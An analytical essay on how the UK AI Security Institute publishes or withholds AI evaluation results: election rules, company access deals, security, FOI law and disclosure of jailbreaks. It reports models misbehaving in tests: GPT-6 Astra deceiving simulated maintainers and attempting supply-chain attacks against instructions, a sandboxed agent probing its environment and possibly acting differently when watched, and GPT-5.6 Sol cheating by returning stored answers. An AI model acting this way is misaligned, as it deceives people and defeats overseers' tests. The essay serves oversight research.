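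This pattern fits the rules. A software update appears in a catalogue that few people other than programmers read, contains nothing about government policy, and is unlikely to distract anyone from the candidates. A blog post reaches a wider audience and is usually meant to attract attention. But AISI's changelog records what changed in the code, not who approved it. Someone may have decided that Inspect updates could continue, or perhaps nobody thought of a version number as a publication.

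The election can't explain the whole 95-day gap on the blog. The formal restrictions covered about 41 of those days, and the gap continued for seven weeks after the election. Its cause is not documented, but several explanations are plausible. AISI had just published three items in four days and may have had little else ready. New ministers had arrived, and officials may have wanted to brief them before publishing anything. August is also a slow month in Whitehall.

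The blog was not especially busy before the election either. It had eight entries between 5 February and 20 May, with one gap of 33 days, so six weeks without a post would not have been very unusual for a young institute. Researchers may also have posted papers elsewhere that summer. The dates are consistent with AISI having held back research because of the election, but they don't prove that it did.

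The AI Security Institute kept publishing in the three weeks before the 2026 local elections, with five dated posts between 20 April and 5 May. One was about a paper on how the wording of a question affects a chatbot's tendency to flatter the user. Another, two days before the vote, announced a partnership with Microsoft. A department would almost certainly have postponed that kind of news in a general election.

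AISI also published evaluations of named models that spring. Its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is undated but listed between the entries for 28 April and 5 May, so it probably came out in the last ten days of the campaign. The assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview falls between 23 March and 20 April. Neither had an obvious connection to Scotland, Wales or local councils. Inspect, by then a mature project, went through 13 versions between 16 April and 6 May.

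This is what one would expect from the two sets of rules, but by 2026 AISI also had more staff and published far more often than it had two years earlier. It would probably have been busier that spring than in the summer of 2024 regardless of the Cabinet Office's rules.

### The dispute over scientists

Scientists had complained about pre-election rules for years before AISI existed. During the 2017 general election campaign, the Science Media Centre, which helps journalists find scientists to interview, and 11 other organisations wrote about the rules to Sir Jeremy Heywood, then head of the civil service. *Purdah guidelines and what they mean for scientists* (Main, 2017) reproduces the whole exchange. Sarah Main was director of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which had signed the letter.

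The signatory organisations accepted that civil servants should leave airtime for campaigning, but complained that the restrictions had spread to everyday scientific work. Some researchers had declined to comment on a new study of climate change. Scientists at public agencies and research institutes were nervous about discussing a drought. University researchers felt unable to comment on the government's draft air quality plan because they sat on an independent committee that advised the government on pollution. The organisations pointed out that journalists would cover these subjects during the campaign whether or not the best experts were available.

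Bob Ward, who worked at the Grantham Research Institute, a climate research centre at the London School of Economics, made a similar complaint. In *Environment researchers gagged during general election* (Ward, 2017), he blamed inconsistent and over-zealous use of the rules for silencing university researchers. The fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *Why has the predatory bird monitoring scheme gone to ground*, extended the complaint to analysts and scientists employed by the government. It argued that the rules left them speaking only in response to questions, if at all, and kept information from the citizens who had already paid for it.

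The letter's signatories wanted confirmation that the restrictions did not apply to university scientists, even those with public grants or seats on advisory committees. They wanted working scientists in public research bodies to be free to discuss new research and answer journalists' questions about science in the news. They also called for a full consultation and review of the rules straight after the election.

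Heywood replied two days later and gave them most of the assurance they wanted about university scientists. The principles, he wrote, "have never been about restricting commentary from independent academics", and researchers with public grants should speak under their university's name. Staff of public bodies, however, should not comment on politically controversial matters or volunteer their views in high-profile debates. He also turned down the full review, though he said the Cabinet Office would look back at how the guidance had worked, as it normally did after an election. A Cabinet Office spokesperson gave The Independent the same assurance about academics.

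This left some people unsure which rules applied to them. Main counted three sets of guidance in circulation, some stricter than others. She asked whether scientists at places such as the British Antarctic Survey, who were public employees but not civil servants in a ministry, now had to behave like officials. She thought a scientist could explain a drought or the effect of pesticides on bees without entering a high-profile political argument. That may be true of bees, but it would be risky to assume so in a constituency with many farmers, where pesticides could be an election issue.

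Further talks with the Cabinet Office led to a change in the guidance in April 2018, which Fox called "a significant victory for openness in science". Under the new wording, the principles were not meant to restrict independent sources such as academics, and public bodies were not to go beyond them when writing their own rules. Sue Gray, the official then in charge of the guidance, was worried that organisations were writing "guidance on guidance" and making it stricter each time (Fox, 2024, *pre election period*).

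The later version of the wording explicitly covers academics who hold public appointments or non-executive roles in government. It appeared in the guidance for the May 2024 local elections and again in 2026, but the 2024 general election guidance contains no such sentence. Fox sent her reminder to scientists on 23 May, before the general election guidance was out. She quoted the local election version and promised to check that it still applied. The University of York's *UK General Election 2024* (2024) also relied on the earlier wording when it told staff to carry on as usual.

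The omission probably made little difference, because the general election guidance was addressed to civil servants and public bodies. Stian Westlake, who led the Economic and Social Research Council, one of the main public funders of social science, also wrote that the council placed "no constraints" on what university researchers could say before the election, according to Research Professional News' *ESRC clarifies rules on making political comments* (2024).

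The restrictions still apply to AISI's own researchers because they are civil servants. Even Fox, who fought hardest for the change, thought the restrictions were a good idea for civil servants. Departments can also enforce them. The Department for Education's *Pre-election periods* warns its researchers that a breach could be "a serious disciplinary offence", and requires a senior officer's approval before they interview users of a public service. Making AISI a separate public body would not lift the restrictions, since the 2024 guidance also applied to the staff of such bodies.

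An outside professor who advises AISI can speak more freely than its staff. If a company had released a worrying model in June 2024, she could have explained the danger on the radio, provided she spoke for her university and disclosed nothing confidential. The AISI researcher who had tested the model would probably have had to stay silent until July. If the two had written a paper together, the professor could still have discussed the subject, but whether she could post the paper herself would presumably have depended on her agreement with AISI.

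## What may be published about a company's model

Elections interrupt AISI's publishing for a few weeks every few years. AI companies influence it all year round, because AISI depends on their goodwill for early access to models. They also have a commercial interest in what AISI publishes, since a bad result may put off customers and a very detailed report may reveal to competitors how the model works.

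### What each side gets from early access

Companies usually add safeguards to a model, including classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous activity. To find out what the model itself would do, AISI needs the developer to switch these filters off as well as provide an early copy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI tested OpenAI's model in 2026 without its cyber classifiers. The public version has those classifiers, so AISI would still need OpenAI's help to run this kind of test after the launch.

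Evaluators also want to read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Developers can limit this access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's tests and risks. According to the card, Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. Apollo had no such access to the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company annoyed with an evaluator could make its tests less informative, without ending the agreement, by offering fewer days or hiding the chain of thought.

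The company gets free help from specialists in return. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. Criminals might otherwise have found the flaws first. A company can also tell customers and governments that a public body has tested its model.

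Publication can put this exchange at risk. Suppose AISI has a damaging result about one model and expects a stronger model from the same company in three months. If it publishes, the public learns about the first model, but AISI may get less access to the second, which is probably more dangerous. A conscientious official could soften the report for that reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

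### The February 2024 statement

Three months after its launch, AISI set out its publication policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It would aim to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security.

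The argument about manipulation is that developers who knew the test questions could train a model to answer them. The questions could also end up in its training data by accident. In either case, the model's score would be a poor measure of how it handles new problems. This is a good reason to keep the questions private, but a weaker one for hiding how AISI scores the answers or how many times it runs each test, which readers need to know to judge a result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and document their metrics, datasets and protocols.

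AISI soon became more open about its methods than the statement suggested. In its technical update that May, AISI (2024) said it measured whether a model complied with a harmful request, answered a question correctly or completed a task. It sometimes used another language model as the grader and, where necessary, compared that model's grades with those of human graders.

The policy on results is vaguer. AISI gave no criteria for choosing the "select portion". The restriction on proprietary information protects companies, and the one on national security protects the public. But "sensitive" could cover almost anything, including a result that would embarrass a company or a minister.

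The same document contained some early results. It named AISI's contractors, such as the security company Trail of Bits, but none of the language models. Accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In another test, a model gave biased careers advice about a teenager who liked French and history. It recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time if they were less affluent.

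### What the access agreements may say

An access agreement has to settle what AISI must keep confidential, whether the developer reads a draft, and whether the developer can remove or delay a finding. AISI's February 2024 statement covers only confidentiality, through the restriction on proprietary information, and leaves open whether developers can veto findings.

SecureBio, a non-government organisation that assesses AI models for biological risks, has published its terms. It shows each report to the developer in advance and lets the developer identify confidential business information for redaction from the public version. SecureBio keeps control of the analysis, interpretation and writing. These terms let a company protect a trade secret but not remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. This division seems sensible, and AISI could adopt similar terms, or publish its own if they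 already work this way.

At least once, a developer had very little time to object. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August 2026 that AI agents, including one of OpenAI's models, had behaved in unsanctioned ways during AISI's tests. AISI published its incident report the next day. But that report also covered AISI's own mistakes, so ordinary evaluation reports may follow a slower procedure.

### From colour codes to named models

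AISI first published results for individual models in a May 2024 update, which identified them by colour instead of name. The update covered five models, though AISI wrote that October that it had reported results for four. By the end of 2024 it was naming the models, and by 2026 it was also naming competitors for comparison.

| Report | Is the model named? | Already released? | Figures | Published by |
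|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical update, May 2024 | No, colours only | Yes | Scores for each colour | AISI |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Yes | Yes, but tested before release | Success rates in several risk areas | AISI and its US counterpart |
| o1, December 2024 | Yes | Yes, but tested before release | Success rates in several risk areas | AISI and its US counterpart |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | Not in the headline findings | Covers two years of testing | Trends across many models | AISI |
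| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Yes | As a restricted preview | Results on hacking puzzles and simulated attacks | AISI |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Yes, with competitors | Yes | 71.4% on expert cyber tasks | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Yes, but leading US models are pooled | Yes, but not yet for download | Average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack | AISI and CAISI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, with two earlier models | Yes, but tested before release | Full attacks in 29.2% of runs | OpenAI in part, then AISI |
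| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | Yes, with one earlier model | Yes, but GPT-6.2 tested before release | Success in every completed run | AISI |

Between its o1 report on 18 December 2024 and its alignment tests of three Claude models on 26 November 2025, AISI published no blog post whose title or summary named a particular model it had evaluated. Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. During those eleven months, readers of the blog would have learned much more about methods than about products, though some results may have appeared in developers' system cards.

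The *Trends Report* then combined two years of results. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier. AISI also found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours. These findings are useful to a minister, but they don't identify the models, so a hospital choosing between two models couldn't tell which one took hours to jailbreak.

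AISI did publish a comparison in its GPT-5.5 report, which Digital Today dates to 30 April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on expert-level cyber tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts.

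Companies probably mind this kind of result less than one might expect. A high hacking score is a warning, but it is also evidence that the model is good at difficult technical work, which customers pay for. A report that a model's safeguards failed, or that the model ignored its instructions, has much less commercial value. So AISI's willingness to name models in capability tests is only weak evidence of its independence.

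The timing of publication also favours developers. Every report in the table on a named model came out after the company had released or previewed the model, even when AISI had finished testing beforehand. AISI published its Claude 3.5 Sonnet report four weeks after the upgraded model's release, and its o1 report about two weeks after o1's release. AISI can therefore use a "pre-deployment evaluation" to warn the developer and the government before a launch, but the public finds out later.

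Waiting until launch to publish makes sense because a report on an unreleased model would reveal the company's plans, and the company might still fix the problem or cancel the launch. But it also means that the developer's launch date effectively determines when AISI can publish, whether or not the agreement includes a right to delay publication.

### Kimi K3 and open weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. If a company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can download and run the model. AISI then needs no permission to test it, and the company can't withdraw access if it dislikes the results.

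AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their assessment on 23 July. CAISI (2026) explained that the model's hosting had limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They estimated its overall cyber ability from a single public benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

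The findings were still specific. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model of the previous month, reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

CAISI and AISI named both Chinese models but gave the American figure as an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". They didn't say why. They may have wanted to keep the comparison simple, to avoid telling attackers which model to use, or to avoid upsetting companies that provide access. AISI had published scores for named American models in April, so averaging them was not a general policy.

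The institutes also treated safeguards differently across the models. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability, and noted that the public versions have them. Readers therefore learned that Kimi K3's safeguards had allowed the attacks, but not whether the American models' safeguards would have stopped them. Comparing the public versions would have answered a different question, one more relevant to most users.

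CAISI could do more with a model whose weights were downloadable. It published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, about three weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released that model with open weights. The 21-page report covers general ability and safeguards as well as hacking, and compares GLM-5.2 with named American models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for cyber ability.

AISI doesn't need a company's permission when the model's weights are open, but it loses one of the main benefits of cooperation. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can fix it for every user, whereas copies that people have already downloaded stay as they are. Telling the company privately about a serious flaw in an open-weight model and waiting a month may therefore not make anyone much safer. AISI also can't warn anyone before the release unless the company offers it an early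 copy.

### GPT-6 Astra: an unfavourable result

The Astra evaluation is the best available test of whether AISI will publish findings that are unwelcome to a cooperating company. Before the model's release, AISI examined whether the model would carry out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on. AI systems had recently done this to real targets during security tests.

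AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything outside the exercise, so Astra could not reach a real network. In some runs, Astra deceived simulated developers of software outside the exercise and tried to get harmful code into their projects.

OpenAI published part of the result itself, in a section on AISI's tests in the system card it released with the model on 3 September 2026. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

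AISI published its own report 25 days later. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The 29.2% and the earlier 12% presumably come from different runs or different ways of counting, so it would be a mistake to treat one as a correction of the other.

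The comparison with earlier models mattered because OpenAI was presenting Astra as better behaved than Sol. Astra had 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, and Sol had 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. In AISI's test, Astra completed attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be true, since ordinary coding gives a model less reason to break the rules than a hacking exercise it can't solve.

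The system card's section on AISI's supply-chain test gave no rate for Sol, so on launch day readers could see that Astra had misbehaved, but not that it had done worse than its predecessor. AISI may not have finished testing Sol by then. Socket also pointed out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings in the card. Most people probably read only the announcement, so they would have missed those findings even though they were public.

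AISI cautioned that Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and was sometimes right about why. If it attacked only when it correctly believed they were simulated, the test would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card. AISI also acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards were designed to block the behaviour.

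The report does not seem to have ended the cooperation. On 1 December 2026 AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, about attacks on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. According to the Turkish news site TRT Haber (*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*), OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2, which had come out two weeks earlier. OpenAI therefore probably gave AISI early access to a new model after the unfavourable report in September. This is only one case, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to refuse after several public incidents involving its agents.

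The December report also shows that many people can have an interest in one finding. The Prime Minister saw the results before he spoke about AI on 30 November, and the public saw them the next day. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, published advice to accompany them. OpenAI told journalists that it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the tested version had.

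AISI included many caveats, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) listed them. The simulated company had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 took 15.4 hours and cost $168. TRT Haber reported 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, presumably for the fastest run. Both sets of figures can be checked in a clearance process, but it can't control which set people remember.

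### Criticism of selective disclosure

In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (May 2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed reports that AISI had not obtained access to some companies' models before release. It asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before deployment, summarise the findings, and say whether developers had made changes as a result or refused to make them. It also asked the government to name any company that had denied access and give the company's reasons.

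The general election came a few weeks later, so a new government had to reply. AISI's joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that winter met part of the first request by naming the two models and describing the tests. The committee's other questions are harder to answer from evaluation reports, because reports on models AISI has tested don't cover the models it was refused access to.

By 13 November 2024 AISI had evaluated 16 models, but its blog had given individual results for only four or five, all under colour code names. Its report on Claude came six days later. AISI may have had good reasons for leaving out each of the others, but outsiders couldn't check those reasons.

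The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, criticised voluntary testing more broadly in *Under the radar* (2024). It argued that testing at companies' discretion leads to uneven quality and leaves out evaluators who don't already have a relationship with the company. It also objected that policy proposals let companies choose which evaluations to conduct and did not ensure that bad results would keep an unsafe product off the market. The Astra case fits the last point. OpenAI knew of AISI's findings on launch day, since they were in the system card, and released the model with safeguards it considered sufficient.

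If AISI publishes nothing about a new model, readers can't tell why. The company may have refused access, or AISI may have lacked the staff to test the model. AISI may also have tested it and found nothing unusual, or found something it could not disclose. In February 2024 AISI said that it couldn't test every model and chose by estimated risk, using factors such as the computing power used in training. A short public register of which models AISI had asked for, received and tested could separate these cases without revealing any results.

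Companies might object that a register would turn a voluntary arrangement into a public test of loyalty. They could also respond by offering nominal access that was too limited to be useful. A legal right of access would solve the first problem but not entirely the second, because a company could still do the minimum the law required. AISI's current access probably depends on engineers willing to answer questions and provide unusual versions of a model at short notice, which a law can't easily require.

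More than two years after the committee's report, developers still give access voluntarily. AISI now publishes more names and more unfavourable results than it did then, so the criticism that it hides whose product it is discussing is weaker. It is still open to the criticism that outsiders can't see what is missing.

### What a freedom of information request could obtain

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to request information held by government departments, including information held by AISI. Two of the Act's exemptions are especially relevant to companies' models.

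Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm somebody's commercial interests. The department can withhold such information only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. A result that would hurt sales might be covered by section 43 but still have to be released, for example if it concerned a danger to the public.

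Section 41 covers information that the department obtained from someone else, if that person could successfully sue for breach of confidence over its release. The Act requires no separate public interest test, but officials still have to consider the public interest because it can be a defence to a claim for breach of confidence.

Section 41 covers information "obtained" from someone else, so it fits well if OpenAI sends AISI a confidential description of how a model works. If AISI runs its own test, the score does not come from the developer, so the department would probably have to rely on section 43 unless the score revealed something the company had provided in confidence.

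*Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006) suggests how this might apply to the access agreements themselves. The Information Tribunal considered a request for the council's airport agreement with the airline Ryanair. It held that a concluded contract is not normally information that one side has obtained from the other, because both have agreed its terms, and it decided in favour of release. It also refused to accept the council's guesses about harm to Ryanair without evidence from the airline.

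If the same reasoning applied to AISI, a confidentiality clause would not be enough to keep a whole access agreement secret under section 41. DSIT would also need evidence of commercial harm to withhold information under section 43 to protect a developer's interests. An AI model is a more sensitive subject than an airport, and technical details in an agreement or anything that affected national security could still be exempt. A requester would therefore have a better chance of obtaining the standard terms on confidentiality and review of drafts than the test results of an unreleased model.

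## What is held back for security reasons

By December 2025 AISI had evaluated more than 30 advanced models. It acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies. The main reasons were commercial confidentiality and security. The security concerns would still apply if every company agreed to full publication.

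### Three reasons for withholding

People tend to use "security" for three risks, and each justifies withholding different things. A detail in a report might help somebody cause harm. A published test question might end up in a model's training data and spoil the test. A description of AISI's computer systems might help an attacker get into them.

Suppose a chatbot corrects a mistake in a user's plan for making a poison. AISI could safely report that the model gave expert-level help with chemistry, and how often, but publishing the correction would help someone make the poison. Without the correction, readers can't judge whether the answer was right or how dangerous it was.

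In its May 2024 tests of safeguards, AISI used a public set of harmful requests, which anyone can rerun, and a private set on the abilities that worried it most. Neither set included correct answers to grade against, so AISI checked whether models still answered harmless questions on similar subjects correctly after an attack on their safeguards. The models did, so their harmful answers may have been correct too. The reasoning is sensible, but readers have to trust that the harmless questions were similar.

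Even harmless test questions, such as textbook biology, can need protection because models may be trained on them once they are published, a problem AISI raised in February 2024. Evaluators therefore keep a held-out test set of questions or tasks that they never publish. In May 2024 AISI gave models 95 public hacking puzzles, which might have been in their training data, and 10 private ones that could not have been. The models did about as well on both, so leaked solutions probably didn't explain their scores. But with only ten private puzzles, each worth ten percentage points, the comparison could have missed a small effect.

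The testing platform needs protection from the models as well as from human attackers. For *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026), AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment and told it to find out where it was. The agent identified AISI, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI tightened the environment after each round, but the agent repeatedly found the same information another way. An agent that knows this much might find a way to send information out. It might also realise it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do badly.

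AISI still published a full paper on the experiment, including diagrams of the system and the defences it had tried. On 1 October 2026 it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. So AISI doesn't keep everything about its platform secret, although a weakness is presumably much safer to describe once AISI has fixed it.

| Reason for withholding | What AISI can still publish | What readers can no longer check |
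|---|---|---|
| The detail could help someone cause harm | The subject area, how often the model helped, and how experts rated the help | Whether the answers were correct and really dangerous |
| Models could train on the test | Total scores, types of question and the marking method | Whether the questions were fair, hard enough and free of mistakes |
| The description could expose the platform | The tools, time and computing power the model had | Whether a fault in the set-up helped or hindered the model |

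Sometimes AISI can publish part of a test, as it did with a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of a sealed environment. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, the researchers released scenarios based on known types of weakness and kept a private test set for "security and evaluation integrity reasons". Outsiders can check the method by running the public scenarios and comparing results, though they can't check the private scores this way.

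### What a score on 600 private questions supports

AISI's chemistry and biology test of May 2024 used more than 600 private questions written by experts. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and how to automate or outsource laboratory work. Five models and a group of human experts answered in their own words. The human experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the human experts.

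AISI explained its marking in some detail. Its grading model passed fewer than 1% of the answers that human graders had marked incorrect, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. Agreement between the model and the human graders was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, compared with 0.8 among the humans.

Suppose a model gets 60% of 600 questions right. If the questions are like a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 600), or 2 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on that pool is probably between 56% and 64%. For the same score on a single subject with 150 questions, the margin doubles and the range becomes 52% to 68%.

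That result is useful even to readers who have never seen the questions. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluations support predictions about tasks drawn from the same set. They also put a lower bound on ability, since a model can do at least what it has already done. It is less clear how far an ability carries over to other settings, and AISI didn't claim otherwise. For example, a model that answers questions about laboratory work may still be unable to guide a novice through an experiment.

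But suppose a university team writes its own 600 questions on the same four subjects, and the same model scores 45%. The gap is much too large to be chance. The team's questions may be harder, its graders may be stricter, or some of AISI's questions may be badly written. The team could find out fairly quickly by running both tests, but if it doesn't have AISI's questions, it can only report that the two scores differ.

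In 2024 the team could not even have been sure it was testing the same model, because AISI had labelled the models by colour instead of naming them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders also did not know whether AISI had used the latest versions.

The human scores are also hard to check. Two experts answered each basic biology question, and three answered each question on advanced chemistry and automation. Eleven experts split the advanced biology questions among them. The comparison with "PhD-level" experts therefore depends on a few people, and others might have scored quite differently.

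In December 2025 AISI gave two figures for how well experts did on its private biology test. It wrote that biology PhD holders averaged 40–50%, but its chart put the expert baseline at 38%. The figures may describe different groups, because the baseline included professionals without PhDs. Models probably outperformed experts whichever figure is right, since by then the best models beat the expert baselines by up to 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the choice of figure could change the date when models overtook experts, and outsiders can't repeat the human test to check which is right.

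AISI could reduce this problem by publishing old questions once they become too easy for new models. The questions would no longer be much use as a test by then, and outsiders could judge how good they had been. This would work for questions about textbook biology, but not for those whose answers are dangerous in themselves.

### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Withholding part of the research only helps if other people can't easily work out the missing part. Some developers of biological AI tools, which design proteins and other molecules, publish a paper but keep the code private, perhaps because they want to sell the tool or worry about misuse. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, recommend tiered access, partly because a developer that controls who uses a tool can also oversee how people use it.

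On 26 October 2026 AISI announced a study, carried out with SecureBio, of whether coding agents could get around this kind of control. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, asked four agents to rebuild selected functions of three tools:

- a closed-source tool for designing molecules, which has a published paper but no public code
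- ProteinMPNN, an open-source tool that finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape
- RFdiffusion3, a more complex open-source tool that generates protein structures

Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the original training data and no internet access. The agents also had the full paper in half of the 72 attempts and only the abstract in the other half. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original's performance.

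| Tool | Average score with the abstract | Average score with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-source tool | 100.9% | 99.8% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | No clear success | No clear success | $31.24 |

One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 100% on RFdiffusion3, but it had cheated by returning known protein structures from a stored list. The best genuine attempt, by Claude Opus 5, reached 60%, but almost all of its proteins lacked a common structural feature. The researchers also ran the original RFdiffusion3 code for 12 hours, and it scored zero. The agents may have failed because they didn't have enough time, so their failure is weak evidence that complex tools are safe from copying.

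For ProteinMPNN, the original code reached 89% under the same limits, slightly below the agents' average with the paper, so on this measure having the paper was about as good as having the code. But the code has been public for years, and the agents may have remembered some of it. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with three of 24 for the closed tool.

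The closed tool is therefore the most relevant case for a developer deciding whether to withhold code. The agents matched it even when they had only the abstract. However, the test measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, which is a fairly low bar, and not whether they would do anything useful. The researchers also withheld the tool's name and publication date because of commercial sensitivity, so readers can't independently check the result that matters most for the policy.

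Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code alone doesn't guarantee control over what a tool can do. Shortening the paper may not help much either, given how well the agents did with abstracts. The researchers suggest looking at controls on training data instead, but their experiment didn't test these because every agent received the data. In another post that day, AISI reported that filtering dangerous data out of a protein model's training was effective, but that further training might undo the benefit.

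Managed access still has some use despite the study's results, because a would-be copier may not have the training data and some AI models will refuse to help. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused when the researchers tried to include it. But if a developer publishes a detailed paper and relies on keeping the code private to protect the tool, someone can probably now recreate it for tens of dollars, at least if the tool is fairly simple.

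### Telling the developer first

If AISI finds a weakness that a company can fix, it can use coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the developer privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. Software companies have worked this way for decades. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a typical embargo of a few months. It also describes a coordination centre, founded in 1988, that passes reports to every affected company, so that no single company can suppress a finding forever.

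In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *From bugs to bypasses*, on how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. The two bodies welcomed new company programmes that reward outsiders for reporting bypasses, also called jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended that a programme have a clear scope and that reports be easy to track and reproduce. They also advised developers to deal with the weaknesses they know about before inviting outsiders to look for more.

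Rowe summarised the advice in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, warning that sorting through reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. According to the advice, developers also need mature security processes first, or they may mishandle the reports.

The comparison with software bugs fails in several ways. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing particular lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that weaknesses in such systems are often harder to pinpoint, even though they can be easy to exploit. A developer might block the reported version of a bypass and miss a close variant. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole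 class of attack. If Google is right, a three-month embargo could easily end before there is a fix.

A bypass may also work on several companies' models. If AISI published as soon as one company had fixed the problem, it would put the others at risk, so it may have to tell them all and wait for the slowest. The severity of a bypass depends on what the model can do and where people use it. The NCSC and AISI left open how to judge severity and to what extent reporting programmes should be public.

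Many AI companies aren't ready to receive reports of weaknesses. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked at 264 companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

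AISI has better contacts with developers than an independent researcher does. In May 2024, it gave each developer detailed findings on that developer's model. Such contacts help get a weakness fixed, but they don't determine when the public will hear about it. The researcher and the company need to agree on a deadline for that, or at least on what each may say after the fix.

### The national security exemption

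Besides the exemptions that can protect companies, the Freedom of Information Act has two for security. One of these, section 24, covers information that a department needs to withhold to safeguard national security. The department has to show that withholding it is reasonably necessary, but not that release would certainly cause harm. It must then apply the same public interest test as for commercial harm.

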